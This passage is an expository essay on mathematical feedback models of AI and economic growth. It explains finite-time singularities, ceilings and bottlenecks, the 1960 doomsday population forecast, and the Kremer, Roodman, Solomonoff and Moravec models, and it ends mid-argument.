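# Unbounded forecasts and limits to growth in feedback models of AI progress

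## When compounding growth reaches infinity, and when it does not

Feedback models of AI progress are mathematical models in which the current level of AI affects how fast it improves. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". AI systems now write part of the code for their successors, and economists, computer scientists and forecasters have turned Good's feedback loop into equations that produce dated forecasts. In some of these models, the level of AI has no upper limit, and in a few it reaches infinity on a specific date, as world population did in a 1960 forecast.

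Many of them build on one equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p$$

Here $A$ is the quantity that grows, such as a population, an economy's stock of technology or the efficiency of AI software. The left-hand side is the speed at which it grows. The constant $k$ scales that speed and includes the effect of anything outside the feedback loop, such as a fixed stock of chips. The feedback exponent $p$ measures how strongly $A$ drives its own growth. When $A$ doubles, the speed of growth is multiplied by $2^p$. At $p = 1$ the speed doubles along with $A$, so the percentage growth rate stays constant. If $p$ is above 1, the percentage rate rises as $A$ grows, and if $p$ is below 1, it falls. In economic models of research, $p$ depends on how far extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

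### Solving the equation

Dividing both sides by $A^p$ and integrating from the starting level $A_0$ gives, for any $p$ other than 1,

$$A(t) = \left[A_0^{1-p} + (1-p)kt\right]^{1/(1-p)}$$

At $p = 1$ the solution is the familiar exponential, $A(t) = A_0e^{kt}$. For $p$ below 1 the bracket gets steadily larger and $A$ grows as a power of time: in a straight line at $p = 0$, as the square of time at $p = 0.5$. For $p$ above 1 the factor $1-p$ is negative, so the bracket shrinks. It also now carries a negative power, which means that $A$ becomes infinite at the moment the bracket reaches zero. That moment is

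$$t^* = \frac{A_0^{1-p}}{k(p-1)}$$

This is a finite-time singularity, and growth of this shape is called hyperbolic growth. The formula appears in otherwise unrelated fields. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones) derives it for an economy in which machines do all the research. *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations with noise* (Ceballos-Lira, Macías-Díaz and Villa, 2010) derives it for cracks that spread through a material under repeated load.

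Set $k = 1$ and $A_0 = 1$, with time in any unit, and the exponent makes the following difference.

| Feedback exponent | Time to grow 1,000-fold | Time to grow 1,000,000-fold | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.5$ | 61 | 1,998 | never |
| $p = 1$ | 6.9 | 13.8 | never |
| $p = 1.2$ | 3.74 | 4.68 | 5 |

With $p = 1$, the second thousandfold gain takes as long as the first. With $p = 0.5$, the second takes more than thirty times as long as the first. With $p = 1.2$, the second takes less than one unit of time, and infinitely many more thousandfold gains follow in the next 0.32 units.

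The doubling times explain how that can happen. With $p = 1.2$, the first doubling takes 0.65 units, and each later doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the one before it. Infinitely many doublings therefore take a finite total of 5 units, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on add up to one. With $p = 1$, every doubling takes 0.69 units, so the total grows without limit. The two curves are close together early on. At $t = 1$, $A$ is 3.1 in the $p = 1.2$ model and 2.7 in the exponential one.

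The date of infinity is much more sensitive to the exponent than the dates of large finite gains are. Lower $p$ from 1.2 to 1.1 and the singularity moves from 5 to 10; lower it to 1.01 and the singularity moves to 100. Over the same range the first thousandfold gain moves only from 3.74 to 4.99 and then to 6.67. So a forecaster who knows that $p$ lies somewhere between 1.01 and 1.2 has a twentyfold range for the singularity, and less than a twofold range for the event that would matter first. (Uncertainty about $k$ is simpler, since halving $k$ doubles every date alike.)

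### Two senses of "unbounded"

Growth is unbounded if it passes every level, given enough time. All three rows of the table are unbounded in this sense, even though one takes 1,998 units to grow as much as another does in 4.68. A finite-time singularity is a stronger property, because growth passes every level before a fixed date. Critics and defenders of AI forecasts often misunderstand each other because they use one word for both properties.

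Diminishing returns, where each further gain takes more effort than the last, lower $p$. If they bring it down to 1 or below, the singularity disappears, but growth still has no ceiling. If $p = -1$, for example, the speed of growth halves each time $A$ doubles. $A$ still grows as the square root of time and reaches a thousand times its starting level at about $t = 500{,}000$. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists even harsher cases. If the speed of growth falls as $e^{-A}$, then $A$ grows as the logarithm of time. It eventually passes every level, but a thousandfold gain would take a number of time units that is 435 digits long, which is a standstill for any practical purpose. We can therefore infer very little about what will happen in a century from the fact that a model has no ceiling.

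Aghion and his co-authors distinguish two types of growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, growth rates rise without bound but remain finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Ordinary exponential growth is neither, because its rate is constant. The power-law equation cannot produce Type I growth, because it has a singularity whenever $p$ exceeds 1. Type I growth requires a different equation, and we need a more general test to tell whether such an equation has a singularity.

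### A test for any growth law

Let the speed of growth be any function of the present level, $dA/dt = f(A)$. Climbing a small step $dA$ takes $dA/f(A)$ units of time. Adding up the steps gives the time for the whole climb:

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If the integral is finite, the model has a singularity, and the integral gives its date. If the integral is infinite, $A$ takes infinitely long to reach infinity. W. F. Osgood published this criterion in 1898, and *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) gives a modern statement of it. The criterion requires only that $f$ meet a mild smoothness condition and stay positive at every level above the start, since growth stops wherever $f$ falls to zero. For $f(A) = kA^p$, the integral is finite exactly when $p$ is above 1, and it gives the same date as before.

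Growth can be superexponential without reaching infinity in finite time. An example is $f(A) = A\log A$, starting above $A = 1$ (at 1 the logarithm is zero, so $A$ would stay constant). The percentage growth rate is $\log A$, which rises without limit, so growth is superexponential. But the integral of $1/(A\log A)$, which gives the time needed to reach a given $A$, is $\log\log A$. This also rises without limit, though very slowly, so $A$ stays finite at all times. The solution is a double exponential, $A(t) = A_0^{e^t}$.

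Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, derive this kind of growth for an economy in which machines can do all the work and technology improves at a steady rate. The number of robots doubles in one year and triples in the next, and the growth rate itself grows exponentially, but there is no date at which output becomes infinite. Ord suggests that AI research could follow the same equation. If $A$ is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to $\log A$ because they learn from one another's work, the total is proportional to $A\log A$. He concedes that in a smooth model like this the zone between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and that slightly stronger or weaker returns would push the process out of it. His later argument about generation time, the time it takes to complete one feedback loop, makes the zone much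 wider.

Growth without a singularity can be faster than growth with one until shortly before the singularity. If both laws start at $A_0 = e$ (about 2.7) with $k = 1$, the $A\log A$ law reaches a thousandfold gain at $t = 2.07$ and a millionfold gain at 2.70, while the $p = 1.2$ law reaches them at 3.07 and 3.84. The $p = 1.2$ law overtakes only near its singularity at $t = 4.09$, by which time $A$ is roughly $10^{26}$ under the $A\log A$ law.

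This matters for proposals that treat the absence of a singularity as a safety standard. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) applies Osgood's integral to AI capability and proposes power caps and throttles that would keep the integral infinite. These controls would prevent capability from becoming infinite in finite time, but they would still allow a gain of $10^{26}$ in four units of time. The paper also proposes separate controls that hold capability below a chosen level, and these are more important.

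Few realistic models reduce to a single $f(A)$, but comparing them with a simpler law is often enough to tell whether growth reaches infinity in finite time. Jafari and colleagues state mathematically that if growth is always at least as fast as $kA^p$ for some $p$ above 1, the singularity arrives no later than the $t^*$ of that simpler law; if growth is never faster than a law with $p$ at or below 1 and a bounded $k$, there is no singularity. Ichida uses comparisons of this type on systems in which growth depends on an accumulated and slowly fading memory of past levels. In one of these examples, the memory alone causes the singularity, and the quantity would stay constant without it. A stock built up from past results can therefore close a feedback loop that does not appear in an equation for present levels alone.

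The integral runs to infinity, so data from a finite period cannot show whether it converges. Ord points out that if growth were 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the month after and so on for ever, $A$ would grow as $e^{0.05t^2}$, which is superexponential but finite at every date. The first few months would still look like the approach to a singularity.

### Ceilings, speed limits and bottlenecks

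A ceiling is a finite level at which growth stops or towards which it levels off. The usual way to add one is to multiply the speed of growth by a factor that falls to zero at the ceiling $K$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p\left(1-\frac{A}{K}\right)$$

With $p = 1$ this is the logistic equation, whose S-shaped solution ecologists use for populations that fill their habitat. The same factor also removes the singularity when $p = 1.2$. With $K$ at one million, $k = 1$ and $A_0 = 1$, $A$ is about 990,000 and levelling off at $t = 5$, where the equation without the factor reaches infinity. But the first thousandfold gain arrives at almost the same time, 3.7444 instead of 3.7441, because $A$ is then only a thousandth of the ceiling and the factor has barely slowed its growth. No measurement of AI progress could detect that difference. Even a ceiling of 2,000, only twice that level, delays the thousandfold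 gain by less than 6 per cent, to 3.95.

A distant ceiling of this kind therefore sets where growth ends but barely changes the early dates. However, this result depends on the form of the factor that slows growth. If the factor is instead $1 - \log A/\log K$, which falls by the same amount with every tenfold gain, and the ceiling stays at one million, growth at $A = 1{,}000$ is half as fast as it would be without the ceiling. The first thousandfold gain is then delayed to about 4.8. Two modellers who agree on the exponent and the ceiling can thus differ by more than a quarter on the date solely because they chose different slowing factors.

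Ord lists several possible limits at very different levels. The limits of intelligence itself, or of the intelligence that a given amount of energy and matter can support, may be extremely high. The limits set by the best possible silicon chip or neural network may be far lower, and a shortage of training data in some domains could stop progress even earlier.

A ceiling can also arise without such a factor in the equation if the inputs outside the loop shrink. Ceballos-Lira and colleagues extend Osgood's test to the case where $k$ changes over time. In the $p = 1.2$ example, the singularity occurs when the running total of $k$ reaches 5, which is at $t = 5$ if $k$ stays at 1. If $k$ decays continuously at 10 per cent per unit of time, the singularity moves to $t = 6.9$. If it decays at 25 per cent, the total never exceeds 4, and $A$ levels off at 3,125.

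A speed limit is a cap on how fast the quantity can grow. A cap on absolute speed eventually makes $A$ grow linearly, while a cap on the percentage rate eventually makes it grow exponentially. Either way, the singularity disappears, but $A$ still grows without bound. Trammell and Korinek describe a cap on the percentage rate that arises because some experiments must be run one after another. Beyond a certain point, adding researchers cannot speed up the sequence, and automating research only brings the economy to its maximum growth rate sooner. Ord thinks a minimum generation time is a particularly likely source of such a cap.

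A limit on how fast $A$ can grow can change the dates of large but finite gains far more than a distant ceiling on its level does, so a modeller who cares about those dates should consider the speed limit first. If the growth rate in the $p = 1.2$ example is capped at twice its starting value, the cap takes effect at $t = 2.5$, when $A$ has grown only 32-fold. The thousandfold gain then comes at 4.2 instead of 3.74, and the millionfold gain at 7.7 instead of 4.68.

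A bottleneck is an input that limits total output because other inputs cannot replace it. Suppose a research project spends half its time on writing code and half on waiting for experiments. Even an AI system that writes code instantly would only double the project's speed. Aghion and colleagues argue that, similarly, even if a superintelligence made productivity infinite in some tasks, an economy's output would still depend on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve. They contrast computing, where machine speeds have risen by a factor of about $10^{11}$ since the Second World War, with power plants, whose efficiency has risen only modestly and is limited by the laws of thermodynamics.

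A bottleneck's effect on growth depends on whether the scarce input itself grows and how far other inputs can replace it. If nothing can replace it, a fixed input caps output, while an input that grows at a steady rate eventually holds output growth to that rate. The limit is milder when other inputs can partly replace the scarce one. Trammell and Korinek model a fully automated economy in which a fixed stock of land receives 5 per cent of income, and land and machines can partly replace each other. The fixed stock of land makes growth exponential rather than superexponential, but at twenty times the rate of technological progress. They doubt that a hard resource limit will bind in the foreseeable future, and note that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth.

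### The range over which the equation has to hold

Few if any of the people who build singular models expect a real quantity to become infinite. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does. Some earlier writers may be exceptions. Aghion and colleagues read the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge as predicting a true Type II event, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as expecting Type I around 2045. Modelers usually claim only that the equation fits better than an exponential for part of the growth period, and that something outside the equation starts to govern growth before $t^*$.

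That stretch can be brief and still include a very large rise in $A$. In the example with a ceiling of one million, the equation without the ceiling predicts when $A$ will reach each level to within 0.07 time units, until $A$ has grown 500,000-fold. Within the next 0.3 units, it becomes completely wrong. Whether it is a good model depends on whether one wants to forecast the 500,000-fold gain or what comes after it. The objection that nothing real is infinite doesn't count against the forecast of the 500,000-fold gain. To dispute that forecast, a critic has to show that the exponent is too high or that a limit takes effect early.

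Infinity would also be unremarkable for some measures. Engineers rate a system by its mean time between failures, which becomes infinite if the system stops failing. Ord points out that the same event, measured as the percentage of tasks done correctly, is simply a rise to 100 per cent.

Engineers who study metal fatigue already use a singular equation in this limited way. Experiments show that a crack's growth speed rises as a power of its length, with an exponent that depends on the material. If the exponent is above 1, the length given by the formula becomes infinite at a finite time. Ceballos-Lira and colleagues consider a crack in an aircraft wing. The crack can't grow longer than the wing's width, so the maintenance crew needs to know when it would cross the wing, which is earlier than the time at which the formula reaches infinity.

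## The 1960 forecast of infinite population in November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, fitted a singular growth equation to the human population. They titled their article in *Science* "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", after the date on which the equation gives an infinite population.

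The usual population model at the time was the logistic curve, in which crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues accepted it for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes, which compete for food and can't communicate. People can communicate, so they can cooperate against nature instead of competing with one another. A larger population might then be safer and better supplied, and its percentage growth rate might rise with its size. They therefore set the growth rate proportional to a power of the population $N$:

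$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0N^{1/k}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad N(t) = \frac{K}{(t_0-t)^k}$$

They estimated the constants by least squares from 24 published estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ. The fit gave $K = 1.79\times10^{11}$, $k = 0.99$, and a date of infinite population $t_0$ of 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent. The feedback exponent is $1 + 1/k$, or 2.01, so a doubled population grows at about twice the percentage rate and adds about four times as many people a year. Each doubling takes about half the time left before $t_0$.

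A date of 2026.87 falls on 13 November, which is a Friday and would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday. The forecast had a margin of 5.5 years, so the choice of day was obviously a joke. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumes that the prediction of infinity was also a joke. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* took it more seriously and introduced von Foerster as the latest scientist to warn of extinction. The original paper supports both readings. It jokes about space travellers who are denied a permit to re-enter the Earth, but it also argues that the world should halve its birth rate and claims "considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding people for at least three more generations.

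"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" defended its date with imagined earlier forecasts. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the population figures of his day to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper's own forecast extrapolated only 4 per cent beyond the last observation, measured in calendar time. But on the fitted curve, the population had doubled fewer than five times over the whole period of the data and would have to double infinitely many times in that last 4 per cent.

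### How the formula compares with the actual population

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Date | Formula | UN estimate | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1975 | 3.62 | 4.07 | 11% too low |
| Mid-2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | 14% too high |
| Mid-2020 | 28.6 | 7.89 | 3.6 times too high |
| 7 October 2026 | about 1,700 | 8.3 | about 200 times too high |

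In October 2026, five weeks before the date, the forecast has plainly failed, even allowing for its stated margin of error. With $t_0$ set 5.5 years later and the other constants unchanged, the formula still overestimates the 2020 population, at 15 billion.

For more than thirty years, though, the formula's forecasts were too low. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that in 1994, about halfway to the date, the population was still above the forecast. On current UN estimates, it fell below the forecast at about that time.

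Growth rates had diverged from the formula much earlier. The formula implies average annual growth of 1.6 per cent in the 1960s, 1.9 per cent in the 1970s and 2.4 per cent in the 1980s. The population figures Kremer compiled give 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 per cent. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts peak growth at 2.1 per cent in 1968, while *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth* puts it at about the same rate in 1962. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, dates the end of the fit to 1970, which is right for the growth rate. The population took another two decades to fall below the curve because rapid growth in the 1950s and 1960s had put it well above.

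### The missing limit

Population growth stopped accelerating because people had fewer children as they became richer. Von Foerster and his colleagues had expected humanity to be "squeezed to death" unless it built a control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to hold families to just over two children. They mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. Women now have a little over two children on average, compared with about five in 1960, and in most countries the decline happened without compulsion.

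World population totals up to 1960 showed no sign of this limit. In Kremer's figures, annual growth rises from 1.1 per cent in the 1930s to 1.3 in the 1940s and 1.8 in the 1950s, which is faster than the formula required. Any ceiling based on those numbers would have been a guess. Even with data up to 1990, Kremer found little statistical evidence of a break at 1970 when he gave less weight to growth rates measured over short periods, though a regression that weights all periods equally does show one.

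National figures were more informative. In Sweden and Germany, population growth had risen and then fallen as the countries industrialised, and the demographer Frank Notestein had described this pattern, now called the demographic transition, by 1945. The pattern looked less reliable in 1960 because fertility had risen again in some of the richest countries during the post-war baby boom. Still, a forecaster who looked at countries separately could have identified the right limit on growth. Its timing was much harder to predict because it depended on when people in Asia, Africa and Latin America would start having smaller families.

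Within months, Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961) debated the article with von Foerster, Mora and Amiot in *Doomsday*, published in the 24 March issue of *Science*.

One objection is that, from May 2025 onwards, the formula has the population doubling in less than nine months, which is shorter than a pregnancy.

### Kapitza's ceiling

The Russian physicist Sergey Kapitza made a similar objection in 1996 and changed the equation to meet it. He set $k$ to exactly 1, so that the population grows at a speed of $C/(T_1-t)^2$, where $C$ and $T_1$ correspond to von Foerster's $K$ and $t_0$. Then he added the square of a time constant $\tau$ to the denominator:

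$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{C}{(T_1-t)^2+\tau^2}$$

Centuries before $T_1$, the extra term is negligible and the population follows almost the same hyperbola as before. At $T_1$, the speed of population growth peaks at $C/\tau^2$ instead of becoming infinite, and then it falls at the same rate it rose. The total number of people added is finite, so the population levels off at $\pi C/\tau$.

Kapitza's preferred fit had $C$ at 186 billion, $T_1$ at 2007 and $\tau$ at 42 years. That implies a peak increase of 105 million people a year and a ceiling of 14 billion, with the population reaching 90 per cent of the ceiling by 2135. For mid-2026 the formula gives 8.9 billion, about 7 per cent above the UN figure. This is much closer than von Foerster's curve, although Kapitza had the advantage of fitting his after the slowdown had begun.

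He interpreted $\tau$ as a measure of human reproductive life and lifespan. That is a good reason for a speed limit, but a speed limit alone sets no ceiling. The ceiling comes from the particular function that Kapitza chose, as we can see by writing the same growth law in terms of the population:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{C}{\tau^2}\sin^2\left(\frac{\tau N}{C}\right)$$

For small $N$, this growth rate is approximately $N^2/C$, as in the old law. The sine, which nothing about human lifespans requires, returns to zero at $N = \pi C/\tau$, and growth stops there.

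The data available to Kapitza also left the ceiling very uncertain. He tabulated six versions of his model with time constants between 55 and 25 years. Their ceilings ranged from 10 to 25 billion, yet all six gave a 1990 population between 5.1 and 5.3 billion. In a later version, Kapitza used a time constant of 45 years, moved the critical date to 2000 and lowered the ceiling to 10–12 billion. The UN currently projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, followed by a slow decline, which Kapitza's equation can't produce because its growth speed is never negative.

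*Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth* lists several other curves that follow the hyperbola until about 1960 and then bend away from it, including sums of exponentials and logistic curves with a delay. It considers Kapitza's curve the most insightful. All of these curves describe the slowdown without explaining why people had fewer children.

### Kremer's account of the feedback

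Kremer's model explains both the acceleration and its end. It starts with an economy whose output depends on technology $A$, population $N$ and a fixed amount of land. Because land is fixed, a larger population with the same technology has less income per head. Following Malthus, Kremer assumes that the population grows until income falls to subsistence level. The population is then as large as technology allows:

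$$N \propto A^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $1-\alpha$ is the share of output that goes to landowners, which Kremer puts at no more than about a third. If the share is a third, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.

The second assumption concerns ideas. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and an invention can benefit everybody at no extra cost. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast, so its growth rate is $gN$, where $g$ is research productivity per person. Putting the two assumptions together gives

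$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}N$$

This is von Foerster's law with an exponent of exactly 2, now derived from a loop in which people produce ideas and ideas make it possible to feed more people. The equation still has a singularity under diminishing returns. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, so that its percentage contribution shrinks as technology advances, the exponent falls only to about 1.67.

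Kremer tested the law on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Annual growth was 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model predicts. Von Foerster's constants imply nearly the same slope, 0.53 points per billion in 1960. When Kremer estimated the exponent from the data instead of fixing it, he got values from 1.9 to 2.4, depending on the weighting and on whether he included the years after 1970. He advised taking these estimates "with a grain of salt".

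The early figures are rough. Many come from the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whom Roodman quotes as saying they had "not often" made numbers up. Kremer points out that random errors are more likely to hide the tendency of larger populations to grow faster than to create it. If an estimate is too low, the growth that follows looks too fast, which makes small populations appear to grow quickly. Kremer also found the pattern in three other sets of population estimates.

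The correlation could still have another cause, such as technology speeding up over time for reasons unrelated to population. Kremer therefore looked for societies that had developed separately. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas nearly cut off contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster.

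By 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technological development as by land area. The Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Density estimates for Tasmania overlap with Australia's, but the Tasmanians lacked several Australian tools, including the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out some 4,000 years after the island was cut off. Kremer calculates that if population had no effect, the chance of this order would be 1 in 120, or 1 in 24 without Flinders Island.

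Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in much besides size. The model matches the regions' ranking better than their population densities. To reproduce the Old World's density, Kremer had to make the feedback more than six times as strong as in his regressions, and even then the model predicted only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas. The comparison supports the direction of the effect but provides little information about its strength.

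Kremer avoids infinite population by dropping the assumption that population adjusts instantly. People can multiply only so fast, so as technology accelerates, population growth eventually can't keep up and income per head begins to rise above subsistence. Higher income at first means more surviving children, but beyond a certain level it means fewer births, and population growth declines. The feedback that drives the acceleration therefore also ends it by raising incomes, without any shortage of food or space. The model explains why population reaches a limit, but the size of that limit depends on how strongly fertility responds to income, a relationship Kremer took from earlier research.

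The long-run outcome depends on returns to research and on fertility at very high incomes. Population may shrink towards zero, level off or keep growing.

### Roodman's forecast for the world economy

Roodman, working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), replaced population with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He considered it a better measure of the capacity to innovate, and its growth had slowed less than population growth. His main series runs from 10,000 BC, when he estimates world product at \$1.6 billion, to 2019, when it was \$73.6 trillion, both in 1990 dollars.

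A hyperbola fits this series well too, but a smooth curve cannot represent plagues, wars or lucky inventions. Roodman therefore built a model in which random shocks continually disturb growth, with lasting effects. He hoped that this would make infinity possible without making it inevitable. In simulations that start in 10,000 BC, the shocks make the date of infinity vary widely. One path reaches infinity before 3000 BC, others have not done so by AD 5000, and the median date is 1527. In simulations that start from the actual 2019 level, the median date is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The calculated probability of never reaching infinity is 1 in $10^{69}$.

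Such a tiny probability holds only if the model is right. Roodman's range covers random events and uncertainty about the constants, but he says it leaves out uncertainty about the form of the equation. One of his tests shows that the form is at least partly wrong. For each of 14 dates between 1600 and 2019, he fitted the model only to earlier data and checked where actual output fell among the simulated paths. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, while the four readings since 1990 were all at low percentiles. The model therefore underpredicted growth during the industrial revolution and predicted faster growth than the world has recently had.

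A different kind of curve may fit the same history. Sandberg describes work by the economist Robin Hanson, who fitted two million years of world product with three exponential modes for hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years. Hanson found that a hyperbola fitted less well. In his account, the growth rate is steady within each era and jumps when a new one begins. It could jump again this century, but the curve does not reach infinity at any finite date.

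Roodman's results are also less independent of the population studies than they look. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so estimates of world product for that period are mainly population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income. His figure for 10,000 BC, for example, is 4 million people at \$400 each. The good fit over the first 11,800 years therefore largely repeats the fit that von Foerster and Kremer had already found.

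Roodman thinks the infinity marks the point at which something the model leaves out becomes important, and he doesn't expect infinite output. One candidate is delay, because new ideas take time to spread and the equation assumes they spread instantly. In a simulation with steps of realistic length, output becomes enormous but stays finite. Another candidate is the natural environment. When he added a stock of natural resources that economic activity depletes, output took off and then collapsed as the resources ran down. He concludes that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could surge or crash. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a personal web page from 2026, fits hyperbolas to five AI metrics and gives a similar interpretation of the date it derives. Only one of the metrics, the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour, pointed to a finite date, in 2034.

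The slowdown in population growth matters for Roodman's forecast because it broke part of the feedback loop behind the historical acceleration. For most of history, more output led to more people, and therefore more inventors. Now extra output mostly raises incomes, and higher incomes tend to reduce births. If machines could do inventors' work, more output would again lead to more ideas, and an economy can build machines much faster than it can raise children. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion, which he expects to be large but finite.

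## Machines that build their successors ever faster

Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than people at designing machines would build an even better one, and so on. To get a date from this argument, a forecaster has to assume how long each machine takes to build the next and how quickly that time shrinks.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

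Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, made such assumptions for computer hardware. His model has two quantities, both set to 1 at the start. One is $c$, the size of the computer science community, counting people and the machines that do the same work. The other is $x$, the computing power that a dollar buys. The number of people stays fixed, and a constant budget $R$ pays for more machines:

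$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = \frac{\ln 2}{4}\,c$$

In the first equation, the same budget adds more researchers each year as computing gets cheaper. In the second, the cost of computing falls faster as the research community grows. When the community consists only of people, the cost halves every four years, roughly the pace in 1985. Once machines have doubled the size of the community, the cost halves every two years.

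For large $c$, the two equations make $c$ grow at a rate proportional to $c^2$. The feedback exponent is therefore 2, almost exactly the value that von Foerster found for population, and $c$ becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive budget. Solomonoff called this the "infinity point". If a year's budget at starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community ($R = 1$), this point comes after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5 years, less than five times as long as with the full budget. Exact integration puts each date about a tenth of a year earlier.

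He needed prices to estimate a calendar date. He guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost \$10 million in 1985, and that 10,000 such machines would match the world's computer scientists. The total of \$100 billion would fall to \$100 million by 2025 through repeated halving. Spending \$10 million a year from then on would lead to the infinity point in about 2036. Somebody would also have to develop the software, and he estimated that a general theory of problem solving alone could take from 1 to 50 years.

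Solomonoff did not expect the community to grow to infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he claimed only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. In the equations, the community doubles in 5.3 years, grows tenfold in 9.8 and grows a hundredfold in 10.9, about six weeks before the singularity. By then computing must be some 8,700 times cheaper than at the start, on top of the thousandfold fall in cost since 1985. He recognised this as the weak point. Costs had fallen because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He could see enough new technologies for "several more orders of magnitude", but his expectation of further progress after that rested only on "a faith based on performance of the past".

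Ord retells the model more simply in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose AI does all the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed then doubles the speed of the researchers too, and so halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third half a year, and the intervals add up to four years:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 4$$

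Computers are twice as fast after two years, eight times as fast after three and a half, and infinitely fast after four.

### How small a speed-up is enough

The roboticist Hans Moravec found that a singularity requires much weaker assumptions than halving the interval every time. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) tried to express mathematically Vinge's claim that machines would create more intelligent successors on ever shorter timescales. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If people produce knowledge at a steady pace, speed then grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, speed becomes infinite at a finite date. If both people and computers produce knowledge, growth looks like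 Moore's law while people do most of the research, then accelerates to a singularity.

Moravec thought his first assumption "surely too optimistic". Some inventions multiply one another's effects. For example, a better sorting algorithm, a simpler processor and a denser circuit each speed up a computer that already has the other two. But other inventions make earlier ones obsolete, so he weakened the link between knowledge and speed. To his surprise, the model still produced a singularity when speed grew only as the square of knowledge, though not when speed grew in direct proportion to knowledge.

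We can see why if we measure knowledge by the number of machine generations. Suppose the first generation takes two years and the $n$th is $n$ times as fast as the first. The later generations take 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 years and so on. Ten generations take 5.9 years, a thousand take 15 and a million take 29, and the total grows without limit. If the $n$th generation is instead $n^2$ times as fast, infinitely many generations fit into 3.3 years. With $n^{1.1}$, they fit into 21 years. In the $n^2$ case, the hundred-and-first generation is only 2 per cent faster than the hundredth, so a singularity can still occur when the percentage improvement per generation shrinks towards zero.

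In 1999 Moravec guessed that growth just short of a singularity would be too fast to compute, but his *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) found slower growth. Multiplying the speed of exponential growth by a logarithm of the present level, as in the $A\log A$ law, gives a double exponential. Multiplying again by the logarithm of that logarithm gives a triple exponential, and each further nested logarithm adds another level of exponentiation. None of these has a singularity, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 produces one.

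In a later exchange with Moravec and Vinge, which Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil argued for a single logarithm. He thought a network's value to each of its $n$ users grows only as $\log n$. He also ruled out stronger feedback because infinite information seemed very unlikely, but that is irrelevant to which equation fits the decades before.

### Feedback that has to wait

Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations assume that an improvement speeds up research as soon as it is discovered. In practice, somebody has to build it into a machine first, and this delay affects a singularity much more than friction does. Friction prevents a singularity only if it grows as fast as the feedback, though a contributor to Robin Hanson's collection *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity* claimed that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", such as glitches or power failures. For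 example, $dA/dt = A^2$ with $A$ starting at 2 reaches infinity at $t = 0.5$. Any fixed delay in the feedback, however short, removes this singularity, but subtracting a loss of $A$ only moves it to $t = 0.69$, even though the loss halves the initial speed of growth.

Ord shows this by replacing smooth growth with steps. Let $A_n$ be the level after $n$ trips round the loop, and let each trip add an amount that depends on the level reached:

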